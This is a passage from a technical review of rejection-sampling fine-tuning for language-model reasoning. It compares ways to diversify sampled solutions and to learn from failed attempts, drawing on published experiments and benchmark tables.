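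The order of numbers and equations matters under this rule, so 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 count as different. Yuan and colleagues chose this on purpose, because they wanted the model to learn that such orders are interchangeable. But it means that 5.25 distinct paths are not 5.25 methods. In one of their examples, Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes. The rule finds five distinct paths:

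- 12/60 = 0.2, then 0.2 × 50 = 10
- 12/60 = 0.2, then 50 × 0.2 = 10
- 50/60 = 0.8333, then 12 × 0.8333 = 10
- 12 × 50/60 = 10
- 12 × (50/60) = 10

A teacher would probably see two methods here, finding the pay per minute or finding the fraction of an hour, with some variation in how the steps are written.

The rule also misses differences outside the equations. It treats two solutions with the same calculations as duplicates even if their justifications differ, and it has nothing to compare in a proof with no equations.

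A more serious problem is that mistakes often produce unusual equations. In another published example, a German class starts with 8 students. Advertising attracts 8 more, a quarter of the newcomers drop out, and then 2 other students leave, so 12 remain. One of the three paths subtracts a quarter of all 16 students, leaves out the 2 later departures, and gets 12 by coincidence. Another reaches 10 instead of 12, then later adds 10 students for no reason, returning to the right total. Both end with the correct answer, 19, and both entered the data as distinct paths.

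The pencil problem shows how removing duplicates changes the proportions. Suppose 86 of 100 samples multiply and subtract, half with 3 × 12 and half with 12 × 3. Four samples take the pencils out of the first box, all with the same equations, and one adds 12 and 16 for no reason.

| | Share with duplicates | Share after removing duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply and subtract | 94.5% | 50% |
| First box | 4.4% | 25% |
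| Unjustified sum | 1.1% | 25% |

Removing duplicates gives unusual but correct reasoning a larger share of the training data, and does the same for rare solutions that reach the right answer by luck. A developer who removes duplicates therefore has more reason to check the reasoning in the rare solutions that remain.

### Training with duplicates and with pooled models

Yuan and colleagues compared the two versions of the data. They also pooled samples from four models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA and LLaMA 2. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

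| Training data | Examples | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions only | 7,500 | 35.9 | 41.6 | 43.0 | 50.0 |
| Own samples, duplicates kept | 400,000 | 43.6 | 46.7 | 46.9 | 53.7 |
| Own samples, duplicates removed | 47,000 | 41.7 | 47.5 | 49.1 | 54.8 |
| Four models' samples, duplicates removed | 104,000 | 49.3 | 50.3 | 52.1 | 55.4 |

Removing duplicates improved three of the four models and cut the training data by almost 90%. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA did better with the duplicates, but they also gave it over eight times as much training. Yuan and colleagues also trained this model on fractions of the larger set, which allows a fairer comparison. It scored 41.1% with an eighth of that set, about 50,000 examples, and 41.7% with 47,000 examples without duplicates. With a sixteenth, about 25,000 examples, it scored 38.3%, compared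 with 41.6% and 40.9% for sets of 22,000 and 28,000 without duplicates. At similar sizes, distinct reasoning paths seem to add between half a point and three points.

Pooling the four models' solutions raised the number of distinct paths per question to 12.84. It also raised accuracy for every model in the table, but variety is only one possible reason. The pool contained 400 samples per question instead of 100, and it let the weaker models train on solutions from stronger ones. Training on the pool instead of a model's own samples added 7.6 points for the weakest model and 0.6 for the strongest, as one would expect if much of the benefit came from the stronger models' solutions. Drawing 400 samples from a single model would have helped separate these effects.

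The 33-billion-parameter model is a better test because the pool contained only solutions by weaker models. Its own samples had not improved its score (54.5%, against 54.6% for human solutions alone). The four smaller models' samples raised it to 56.5%, and combining them with its own raised it to 57.9%. The smaller models were unlikely to be better teachers, so the new paths are a more likely explanation, along with the larger amount of data.

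Models trained on the pool also produced more varied solutions. When Yuan and colleagues drew 100 solutions to each test question, models trained only on human solutions rarely used more than eight different sets of calculations. Those trained on the pool exceeded ten on more questions.

### Raising the temperature

The simplest way to get more variety from one model is to sample at a higher temperature. Raising it from 0.7 to 1.0 increased the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA's distinct paths per question from 2.78 to 4.77, while its correct solutions fell only from 88.7 to 82.4. This was still fewer paths than the smaller models produced at 0.7. Yuan and colleagues did not search for a better temperature because sampling from the large model took too long.

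Raising the sampling temperature soon stops helping. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Instruct make four attempts at each of 1,833 hard programming problems. It solved 42 of them at a temperature of 0.85, 64 at 1.5 and only 34 at 2.5, where the outputs began to break down.

Raising the temperature makes unusual opening steps more likely, but it also makes wrong digits more likely because it affects every token. It doesn't change the ranking of candidates for the next token, so the most likely first token of a solution remains the most likely at any temperature.

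### Adding random vectors to the input

*From Noise to Diversity* (2026) describes a way to disturb mainly the start of a solution. A language model converts each token of its input into an embedding, a long list of numbers. The method appends 10 to 20 random embeddings, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the model's real embeddings. Each sample gets a new set, and the method needs no training.

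The influence of the random embeddings fades as the solution grows. When a model writes a token, its attention mechanism decides how much weight each earlier position gets. In any one part of that mechanism, the random embeddings together receive a weight of

w = L / (L + n · e^g),

where L is the number of random embeddings, n is the number of real tokens so far, and g measures how much more attention a typical real token attracts than a typical random embedding. If g is zero and L is 20, the weight is 17% after 100 real tokens and 2% after 1,000. In the paper's measurements g also tended to grow during a solution, which reduces the weight further.

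Random embeddings caused a larger change at the first token than a temperature of 2 did, and they changed the order of the candidate tokens. Even so, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct solved 73.3% of 500 MATH problems per attempt with random embeddings at a temperature of 1, compared with 20.8% without them at a temperature of 2.

The paper then used the method for RFT. It drew eight new samples for each of 32,737 problems that the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model had solved at most once in four attempts.

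| | Ordinary sampling | With random embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with at least one correct solution | 23.75% | 49.68% |
| Correct samples | 5.54% | 17.45% |
| Average accuracy after fine-tuning, five tests | 42.11% | 43.77% |

The original model averaged 40.26%, and none of the tests used random embeddings. The gain from the new samples is consistent with better coverage of hard problems, but it is weak evidence that using different methods helps. Because three times as many samples were correct, the fine-tuning set contained about 45,700 solutions instead of 14,500. The paper did not compare training sets of equal size or check whether the correct solutions to one problem used different methods.

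The choice of problems also favoured the random embeddings, because the set included only problems that the model had mostly failed without them. Any change to the model's behaviour would probably make it fail on somewhat different problems, and so do better on these. This makes the method useful for filling gaps in a dataset, but coverage would not double on an unselected set of problems.

The method can also reduce accuracy. In the paper, appending random embeddings to plain-text prompts lowered the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 84.2% to 54.1%. A developer would need to test the method on each model and prompt format before a large run.

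### Asking for approaches first

Gurung and colleagues get variety at the planning stage, before the model writes any solution. They use the model itself for every step:

1. The model reads a programming problem and describes four approaches in prose, without code.
2. For each approach, a new prompt gives the model the problem and that approach. It tells the model to derive the approach as if it were its own idea and then write a complete program.
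3. A filter discards any response that refers to the supplied approach.
4. The developer runs the programs on the problem's test cases and keeps those that pass.
5. Fine-tuning uses the original problem and the response, and leaves out the supplied approach.

They compare two ways of doing the planning step. One is Verbalized Sampling, which other researchers had developed for complete answers. It prompts the model to list approaches with an estimated probability for each, but does not force the approaches to differ.

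GROOT, their own method, first has the model draw up a decision tree. The main branches are fundamentally different strategies, and the smaller branches are choices within a strategy. The model then picks four varied routes that each have a good chance of success, and any two routes must differ in at least one decision. For the pencil problem, one main branch might be to find the total and subtract, with smaller branches for multiplying 3 by 12 or adding 12 three times. Another main branch might be to take the pencils from a single box.

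Unlike an answer hint, a supplied approach does not contain the answer. The model still has to write a working program, so passing the tests remains evidence that the solution is sound.

One training problem is to count the trains that run entirely between two given cities, with up to 200,000 trains and 100,000 such queries. When prompted directly, the model wrote programs that compared every train with every query, which can take 20 billion comparisons, and all eight attempts failed. Three of the four programs from GROOT passed, as did one of the four from Verbalized Sampling. That Verbalized Sampling program used an approach with an estimated probability of only 0.10, while the approach rated at 0.95 failed.

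### Results on problems the model rarely solves

Gurung and colleagues trained only on problems that the original model had solved at most twice in 64 ordinary attempts, a pass rate of about 3% or less. The model's usual approach nearly always fails on these problems, so a different approach can help more than it would on easy problems, where the usual one already works.

They used the same rule to choose test problems from LiveCodeBench and OJBench, two programming benchmarks they had not used for training. The table gives the average of the two.

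| Training data | Correct solutions | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| Ordinary sampling, 4 per problem | 44 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| Ordinary sampling, 64 per problem | 749 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| The same at temperature 1.5 | 1,080 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 7.9 |
| GROOT, 4 per problem | 220 | 1.4 | 6.7 | 15.5 |
| Verbalized Sampling, 4 per problem | 194 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 17.5 |

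The extra planning call means the new methods use about 25% more compute per problem than four ordinary samples, which is small compared with the 16-fold difference in sampling that they made up for. Doubling the number of approaches to eight did not help further, and neither did mixing the two datasets.

GROOT produced a much better model than ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1.5. It solved 155 of the training problems, with an average of 1.4 correct solutions to each, while ordinary sampling solved 379, with an average of 2.8, so the amount of correct data cannot explain the gain. The average of 1.4 also means that GROOT rarely collected several correct solutions to the same problem. If variety caused the gain, it was mostly variety across the whole dataset, from approaches that the model would seldom have tried.

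This comparison used only test problems that the original model had failed, so the same selection effect as with random embeddings probably widens the gap. But the gain remained on the complete benchmarks, where pass@8 was 29.4% for the original model, 29.0% after ordinary sampling with four attempts, 32.7% with GROOT and 33.2% with Verbalized Sampling.

A second model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, showed a similar pattern on its own hard problems. Pass@8 was 2.1% after ordinary sampling, 6.4% with GROOT and 8.2% with Verbalized Sampling. But after RL, the three scores were close, at 20.9%, 19.1% and 20.4%. With Qwen, the scores still differed after RL (4.0%, 8.1% and 7.2%), so the lasting value of varied warm-up data seems to depend on the model.

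Models trained on the new data also wrote much longer responses, which could also explain the gains, since longer reasoning can by itself make hard problems easier to solve. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, 28% of responses from the GROOT model and 33% from the Verbalized Sampling model reached the limit, compared with 3% from the original model. Gurung and colleagues did not compare models that reason at equal length or count how many different strategies each trained model used, so their experiment does not show how much of the improvement is due to variety.

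### What training on incorrect solutions shows

Gurung and colleagues also reversed the filter and trained only on programs that failed the tests. The table gives pass@8 on the same hard problems.

| Source of the data | Correct only | Incorrect only | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, 4 per problem | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary sampling, 64 per problem, temperature 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
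| GROOT, 4 per problem | 6.7 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Verbalized Sampling, 4 per problem | 7.6 | 5.4 | 5.3 |

Training on incorrect solutions from the new methods produced a better model than training on correct solutions from ordinary sampling. Gurung and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than correctness. The result shows that most of the gain does not depend on the correct programs. A failed program may still follow a good plan and have only a small bug, and a model can learn from it to consider a wider range of approaches or to reason for longer.

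But the comparison understates the value of correct solutions, because the datasets differ in size. Four attempts at 1,833 problems make 7,332 responses, and only 220 of GROOT's were correct. The incorrect set could therefore contain about 7,100 responses, 32 times as many, yet training on it produced a worse model. About 97% of all responses were incorrect, which also explains why training on all of them gave almost the same result as training on the incorrect ones alone.

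Gurung and colleagues did equalise the sizes in a second task, which was to plan about the next 200 words of a novel. They scored each plan by how much it improved a language model's prediction of the real text. The figures below are the percentages of passages for which at least one of eight plans improved the prediction by 10% or more.

| Source of the data | Best plans | Random plans | Worst plans |
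|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 5.8 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| GROOT | 10.0 | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 10.8 | 9.9 | 8.6 |

Quality matters more when the sets are the same size. GROOT's advantage over ordinary sampling falls from 4.2 points with the best plans to 0.7 with the worst, and Verbalized Sampling's falls from 5.0 to 2.5. Random plans keep most of the advantage, so a developer with varied data may not need a very strict filter.

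The paper also reports that training on the small model's own incorrect solutions gave a higher pass@64 on the two unfamiliar benchmarks than training on correct solutions sampled in the ordinary way from a teacher with 235 billion parameters. The incorrect sets reached 12.8% and 14.8%, and the teacher's solutions 12.4%. The teacher's solutions did better on hard test problems from Cobalt, the collection that supplied the training problems, with 36.5% against 26.4% and 29.1%. The small model's correct solutions beat the teacher's ordinary samples on the unfamiliar benchmarks even with a limit of 16,000 tokens, which suits the teacher's longer style. They reached a pass@8 of 9.3% with GROOT and 10.6% with Verbalized Sampling, compared with 4.5% for the teacher's samples.

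Incorrect mathematics solutions are still unsafe to imitate. A program that fails because it is too slow may be logically sound, but a solution that gets the pencil problem wrong must contain an error. Other methods of using failed attempts show the model which parts were wrong instead of training it to copy the whole attempt.

### Deciding whether two solutions use different methods

All these experiments depend on how they define a different solution, and none of the simple measures distinguishes methods well. Yuan and colleagues compared lists of equations, which counts solutions as different even if they differ only in the order of a multiplication. *From Noise to Diversity* instead converted each solution into a vector that represents its meaning and measured the distances between vectors. Random embeddings raised the average distance from 0.061 to 0.088 and split the solutions into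 more clearly separated groups. These distances also depend on wording and layout, so a larger distance does not necessarily mean that the mathematics differs.

GROOT relies on the model to identify which decisions matter. This works in any subject, even fiction, but a solution may not follow its plan. In the train example, one successful route was to check every train for each query. The program written for it instead sorts the trains and queries and keeps running counts, much like another route in the same tree. Similarly, the plan for Verbalized Sampling's successful program described a sweep through the cities, but the program used a table of precomputed totals. Counting plans would therefore overstate or misdescribe the variety in the training data.

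For word problems, a developer could improve on equation lists by comparing solutions by their intermediate results, ignoring order. In the pencil problem, multiplying and subtracting produces 36 on the way to 28, while the first-box path produces 4 and 24. In the babysitting problem, this method would reduce five paths to three. It would still count two versions of the same calculation as different if one skips a step.

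A language model can compare methods more directly. Gurung and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues, who used a language model calibrated to judge whether correct solutions differ in strategy. Such a model's judgments need to be checked against human judgments on the same kind of problem, because the model could mistake an unfamiliar layout for a new method or miss a small but important change.

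A more practical test is to try both methods on variants of the question. The methods differ in a way that matters if one still works on a variant where the other fails. In Bu and colleagues' decimal example, comparing two sums instead of two numbers is such a variant. Testing variants takes more effort than comparing texts, so a developer might reserve it for the most common question types.

Any measure of diversity should count only valid solutions. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* had GPT-5.4 check one solution with a correct answer for each of 195 geometry problems, without telling it which answers were correct. GPT-5.4 judged 12 of the solutions to be supported by the given facts and rejected 181. People who reviewed 20 of its verdicts agreed with all of them. The solutions came from a 7-billion-parameter model and the problems were unusually difficult, so the rate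 does not apply to easier material. On problems like these, however, several different solutions that reach the right answer may all use invalid reasoning.

### When variety costs accuracy

Variety can lower the chance that a single attempt succeeds while raising the chance that at least one of several does. On the medium-difficulty problems in LiveCodeBench, the original Qwen model solved 32.3% at the first attempt and the GROOT model solved 28.9%. With eight attempts, the original model solved 47.2% and the GROOT model solved 51.5%. The GROOT model is therefore the better choice for a developer who can run tests on eight programs, but not for a user who sees only one.

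Part of this drawback comes from the length limit. The table shows results on the full LiveCodeBench and OJBench tests, but the share of responses that hit the limit comes from a separate measurement on Cobalt training problems.

| Training data, 4 samples per problem | Token limit | pass@1 | pass@8 | Responses that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 8,000 | 21.4 | 29.0 | 3.2% |
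| Ordinary sampling | 16,000 | 21.5 | 29.0 | 0.2% |
| GROOT | 8,000 | 20.6 | 32.7 | 28.2% |
| GROOT | 16,000 | 22.1 | 35.0 | 15.4% |
| Verbalized Sampling | 8,000 | 20.9 | 33.2 | 33.2% |
| Verbalized Sampling | 16,000 | 22.6 | 35.9 | 19.2% |

With the higher limit, the two new methods are also the most accurate on the first attempt, but their responses take more computing time to generate.

It also matters whether the variety comes from planning or solving. Gurung and colleagues varied the temperature separately for each. Raising the planning temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 increased the number of training problems that GROOT solved from 146 to 169, averaged over all the solving temperatures. Raising the solving temperature helped only up to 1.0, and at 2.0 the number fell to 141. Randomness during solving can introduce an error at any step of a good plan, while a strange plan wastes at most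 one sample.

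## Learning from solutions the filter rejected

More varied sampling also produces more failed attempts, and ordinary RFT discards them all. Many contain sound steps, and some use a valid but unusual method with a single mistake. Researchers have tried to use these attempts by masking the faulty steps, following a wrong attempt with a correct one, restarting from the middle of a failed attempt, or training the model to avoid the step that caused the failure. Each method has beaten ordinary RFT in published experiments, though often by only a few points.

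Suppose that 4 of every 10 wrong attempts at the pencil problem start with the first box and then make a mistake. First-box attempts would make up 40% of the rejected solutions, compared with 4.4% of the accepted ones. If models make more mistakes with unfamiliar methods, the rejected solutions are a good place to look for those methods. However, the main experiments measured accuracy, not whether models started using the lost methods again.

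### Masking the harmful steps

SWE-smith is a public collection of about 25,000 runs by software agents, 61% of which fail their tests. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) trained on failed runs from this collection but masked the steps that a critic labeled harmful.

They took 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs. The critic, Claude 4 Sonnet, labelled each step as good, unnecessary or harmful, without knowing whether the run had passed. Labelling 5,000 runs cost $660. A harmful step stays in the context but does not count towards the loss, as with masking in successful runs. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on several versions of the data and ran each resulting model seven times on SWE-bench Verified.

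| Training data | Solved per attempt | Solved at least once in seven attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs only (ordinary RFT) | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| Failed runs only | 28.5% | 42.3% |
| Failed runs only, harmful steps masked | 29.7% | 43.2% |
| Both, no masking | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| Both, masking in failed runs | 32.2% | 45.8% |
| Both, masking in all runs | 29.4% | 41.2% |

The untrained model solved 7.0%, so training on failed runs alone gave most of the benefit of training on successful ones. Adding the failed runs to the successful ones lowered the score by 2.4 points without masking and raised it by 1.3 points with masking.

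That gain is small. Slinko and colleagues give it a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3 points, but they found that two models trained with different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average. The masked mixture also contained twice as many runs as the RFT set. SWE-smith has about 9,750 successful runs, so the RFT set could have been larger. The share of tasks solved at least once in seven attempts did not change, which suggests that the model became more reliable on tasks it could already solve.

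The critic missed most of the harmful steps. On 444 human-labelled steps, it found 28% of the harmful ones, and 60% of the steps it flagged were harmful. It flagged 7.1% of the steps in the failed runs. If its error rates were the same there, about 15% of those steps were harmful. The mask would then have hidden harmful steps making up about 4% of the total, left another 11% in the training signal, and also hidden sound steps making up almost 3%.

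Masking the 4.1% of steps that the critic flagged in successful runs lowered the score from 32.2% to 29.4%, possibly because of the critic's instructions. The critic was told to compare each step with the "shortest correct path you imagined" and to call a step harmful if it departed from that path or made matters worse. A step in a different but valid approach also departs from that path, and in a run that passed its tests, it may have solved the task. Masking in successful runs did help Tao and colleagues, but they masked only turns that had caused certain error messages.

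### Following a wrong attempt with a correct one

TrajFusion, the method in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, puts whole wrong attempts into the training text. A stock phrase such as "Wait... that doesn't seem right. Let's try again." follows each one, and each training example ends with a correct solution. In the paper's illustration, the task is to compute (r + s)(s + t)(t + r), where r, s and t are the roots of a cubic equation. The first attempt gets 7, and the second gets the correct answer, 73.

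The number of wrong attempts in an example is

k = min(k_max, ⌊α · r · u⌋),

where r is the share of samples that are wrong, u is the number of different wrong answers, α controls how readily the method includes wrong attempts, and k_max is a cap. The brackets mean rounding down. The table shows three questions with 16 samples each, for α = 1 and a cap of four.

| Question | Wrong samples | Different wrong answers | r · u | Wrong attempts included |
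|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil problem | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Harder question, scattered errors | 14 | 6 | 5.25 | 4 |
| Harder question, same error each time | 14 | 1 | 0.875 | 0 |

When k is zero, the example is the same as in ordinary RFT. Otherwise the method starts with the most common wrong answers and takes the shortest attempt that led to each. It leaves out questions for which the model produced no correct solution, so it cannot restore questions that the filter removed entirely.

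The paper compared TrajFusion with ordinary RFT on the same problems and the same correct solutions, all generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. With 100,000 training examples, LLaMA3-8B scored 51.4% on MATH with TrajFusion and 48.5% with RFT, while DeepSeekMath-7B scored 59.1% and 56.2%. The gain was larger with only 15,000 examples, where TrajFusion raised LLaMA3-8B's score from 29.5% to 36.6%. On GSM8K, where solutions are short, TrajFusion with 100,000 examples improved LLaMA3-8B's accuracy by only 0.4 points.

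TrajFusion examples are longer than RFT examples, so the extra training text could explain some of the gain. A comparison of two ways to choose the wrong attempts suggests that their content matters too. With about 1.1 wrong attempts per example either way, LLaMA3-8B scored 43.2% on MATH when the attempts reached different wrong answers and 40.7% when they reached the most common one. Raising the maximum number of wrong attempts per example from one to four increased the score from 39.6% to 44.2%, but raising it to six brought no further gain.

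The training loss also covers the wrong attempts, so the model learns to write them. On one test problem, a trained model simplified a trigonometric expression incorrectly, wrote the stock phrase and then found the right answer. The model recovered, but its training may also have encouraged the mistake. Masking the wrong attempts in the loss would remove that risk, but the paper does not test this.

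The format could also discourage unusual methods. If a first-box attempt contains a mistake and the correct solution after it multiplies and subtracts instead, the example shows a valid method being replaced when it only needed correcting.

### Restarting from the middle of a failed attempt

A model can also continue a failed attempt instead of starting over. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Pi and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B make eight attempts at each of 3,000 difficult mathematics problems. They cut each failed attempt in half, sampled five new endings and kept those that reached the correct answer. They trained the model on these endings, with the first halves masked.

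With 6,000 examples in each training set, the model solved 37.5% of problems on AIME 2025 after this training, compared with 34.7% after ordinary RFT and 30.0% before either kind of training. The 14-billion-parameter version solved 45.3%, compared with 43.3% after ordinary RFT.

Part of the advantage may come from a better balance between easy and hard questions. Eight attempts produce an average of 0.8 failures on the pencil problem, which has a pass rate of 90%, and 7.2 on a question with a pass rate of 10%. If new endings succeed as often as fresh attempts, five endings per failure yield 0.8 × 5 × 0.9 = 3.6 solutions to the pencil problem and 7.2 × 5 × 0.1 = 3.6 to the harder question. Each question then supplies half the data, whereas ordinary RFT would take 90% from the pencil problem. Endings that start from a mistake probably succeed less often, but the shift towards hard questions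 would remain. A comparison with RFT data that has the same mix of easy and hard questions would show how much learning to recover adds.

Chen and colleagues did not check whether the first half of an attempt contained an error. If the error comes later, the example is an ordinary correct solution with its beginning masked. Keeping the first three quarters of the attempt instead makes the example more likely to include the error. This change raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 56.7% to 60.0%, but results on six other tests were the same or worse.

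They also report that ordinary RFT got worse with more data while their method kept improving, though their AIME 2025 results qualify this. The table's second round applies the procedure again to cases where the first recovery attempt failed.

| Training data | 8,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RFT | 35.3% | 30.0% |
| Recovery, first round only | 40.0% | 33.3% |
| Recovery, both rounds | 37.7% | 43.3% |

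With first-round data alone, performance declined as sharply under recovery training as under RFT. Only the harder cases from the second round reversed this decline, which again suggests that question difficulty matters. Combining 4,000 RFT examples with 6,000 recovery examples gave 43.5%, about the same as recovery data from both rounds.

After recovery training, the model wrote "I was wrong" 88 times on AIME 2024, compared with 60 after RFT, and "reconsider" 66 times, compared with 29. These counts are consistent with more self-correction, but a model can also write these phrases when it hasn't made a mistake.

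Masking the first half has a drawback for unusual methods, because training then makes the model better at finishing a first-box solution but not more likely to start one.

A language model can instead rewrite the failed attempt. *Guided by Trajectories* (Gong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) does this for runs that use a search engine or execute code. Runs that reach a correct answer are scored on confidence, length and repetition, and a language model rewrites those with low scores, as well as runs that reach a wrong answer. A rewritten run enters the training data if it meets the same quality threshold, and each pair of original and rewritten runs also helps train a reward model for later RL. The confidence score is zero if a run contains words such as "maybe" or "recheck", so this filter would penalise many of the self-corrections that Reflective Recovery tries to teach. A rewrite could keep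 an unusual approach and fix only the faulty step, but the score does not reward this.

### Finding the step that caused the failure

Cutting an attempt at half its length is arbitrary. Two years before *Reflective Recovery*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) looked for the decisive step in a wrong solution in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. They sampled several new endings from each step to estimate the chance of still reaching the correct answer.

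Suppose a wrong solution to the pencil problem has the steps 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 8 = 26. After the multiplication, 95% of new endings might reach the correct answer, 28. After the bad subtraction, perhaps 5% do, because a few correct the mistake. A step's advantage is the change it makes to the chance of success, so the subtraction's advantage is 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90.

Setlur and colleagues cut each wrong solution after the step with the lowest chance of success and paired the result with a correct solution. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. They prove that, for suitably sampled pairs that share an opening, this training has the same optimum as fine-tuning with each step weighted by exp(A/β), where A is the step's advantage and β is a setting. With β = 0.3, the bad subtraction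 would get about 5% of the weight of a step that leaves the chance of success unchanged. Ordinary RFT weights steps much more crudely, giving a weight of one to every step in an accepted solution and zero to every step in a rejected one.

The practical version departs from the theory by pairing a complete correct solution with the wrong solution up to and including the bad step. Training therefore also makes the model less likely to produce the sound steps before the mistake, including those of an unusual opening. Pairing solutions that share an opening would avoid this.

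The students in these experiments were DeepSeekMath-7B and Llama 2 7B, and GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the questions and original solutions. Ordinary RFT on the student's own correct solutions matched the effect of doubling the number of questions, and adding the pairs matched an eightfold increase. Random pairs of correct and wrong solutions gave no improvement over the initial fine-tuning, so knowing where the solution fails seems to be essential. Locating the failures takes 200 extra samples for a question with eight wrong solutions, five steps per solution and five sampled endings per step.

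Setlur and colleagues also show that unmarked mistakes can harm training. They inserted steps that usually lead to wrong answers into solutions that still ended correctly. A model trained on these solutions did worse than the model that had written the solutions. TrajFusion also includes wrong steps but improves accuracy, perhaps because a phrase after each wrong attempt separates it from the correct solution.

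### Training without the filter

Some researchers have trained models directly on solutions with wrong answers, without masks or labels, and got conflicting results. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemma-2-27B write 64 solutions to each question. When a question had both correct and wrong answers, they randomly chose one solution of each kind. They trained smaller models on each kind, and also on human-written solutions.

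The tests included MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The table shows each setup's best test accuracy.

| Student and test | Human-written | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 19% | 23% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 56% | 53% | 52% |
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 29% | 40% | 38% |
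| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MBPP | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MBPP | 40% | 43% | 49% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Countdown | – | 16% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | – | 21% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | – | 18% | 34% |

The main result is that training on a model's wrong solutions can work better than training on people's correct ones. For RFT, the comparison between the last two columns is more relevant, because a developer has to decide which of the model's own solutions to keep. Training on the correct ones scores three to six points higher on MBPP and about twice as high on Countdown. On MATH and GSM8K, the differences are mostly within two points, except that correct solutions have a four-point advantage with Gemma-2-2B.

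Some of the results from training on wrong-answer solutions look better on best scores than on averages. Llama's average accuracy on MATH was 17% after training on human-written solutions, 15% with wrong-answer solutions and 18% with correct-answer solutions.

The slight advantage of wrong solutions on GSM8K may be due to the questions they came from. Gemma-2-27B was so accurate there that Chandra and colleagues obtained only 594 wrong solutions, one per question. They compared these with 594 correct solutions drawn at random from 6,913. The wrong solutions came from questions the teacher got wrong at least once, which are probably harder than average.

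Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, also found little benefit from filtering. They ran over 1,000 experiments for OpenThoughts, a project that builds open training data. They tested each data strategy by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples, usually with DeepSeek-R1 as teacher. They tried many ways of verifying and filtering answers, but none significantly raised the average score across eight tests in mathematics, programming and science.

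These methods included judgments by a language model and agreement among samples, both of which can reject correct answers. Agreement is especially likely to reject a rare correct answer when most samples make the same mistake. So a perfect filter might still help, despite this result.

*daVinci-Agency* (2026) is at the other extreme. It fine-tuned GLM-4.6, a large open model, on the model's own attempts at long programming tasks, each based on a chain of related changes to a real software project. The filter kept attempts that GLM-4.6 itself scored at 0.8 or higher after comparing them with the real changes. Training on filtered attempts raised the average over five benchmarks from 0.405 to 0.421. Training on unfiltered attempts at the same number of tasks lowered the average from 0.405 to 0.205 and the share of SWE-bench tasks solved from 60.8% to 9.0%.

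Ordinary mistakes may not account for the whole collapse. In theory, the average parameter update is zero when a model trains on its own unfiltered samples, but here each task started from code that the model had changed in the previous one, so errors could accumulate. Training on another of the paper's datasets, which contained 2,786 attempts at single changes, lowered the SWE-bench score to 16.6%. The paper attributes this to the lack of links between tasks. So training on this kind of data can do great damage for reasons other than a missing filter.

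### Why the results differ

The effect of training on rejected solutions clearly depends on how wrong they are. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B write deliberately absurd solutions. For a problem in which 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, one solution multiplies by the square root of 24 to find the number of lemons per gallon. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on a mix of such solutions and correct ones. The starting loss in the table measures how unfamiliar the training text is to the model before fine-tuning.

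| Training data | Starting loss | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.86 | 17% |
| Correct | 0.57 | 23% |
| Ordinary wrong solutions | 0.58 | 19% |
| 25% absurd | 0.55 | 18% |
| 50% absurd | 0.59 | 14% |
| 75% absurd | 0.58 | 12% |
| 100% absurd | 0.59 | 8% |

Training on ordinary wrong solutions worked about as well as training on a mixture with 25% absurd ones. In a small manual check, 6 of 10 wrong solutions by Gemma-2-27B had only minor problems, while 4 of 10 solutions with correct answers were fundamentally flawed. For solutions like these, the final answer is only a rough guide to the quality of the reasoning, so filtering by it helps less.

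Countdown is different because choosing the right operations is the whole task. For the numbers 50, 42, 63 and 86 and the target 57, a correct solution is (86 − 50) + 63 − 42. One of the published wrong solutions ends with 86 − 42 + 50 − 63, which is 31. It follows the rules and shows a valid form of answer, but not how to find a combination that works.

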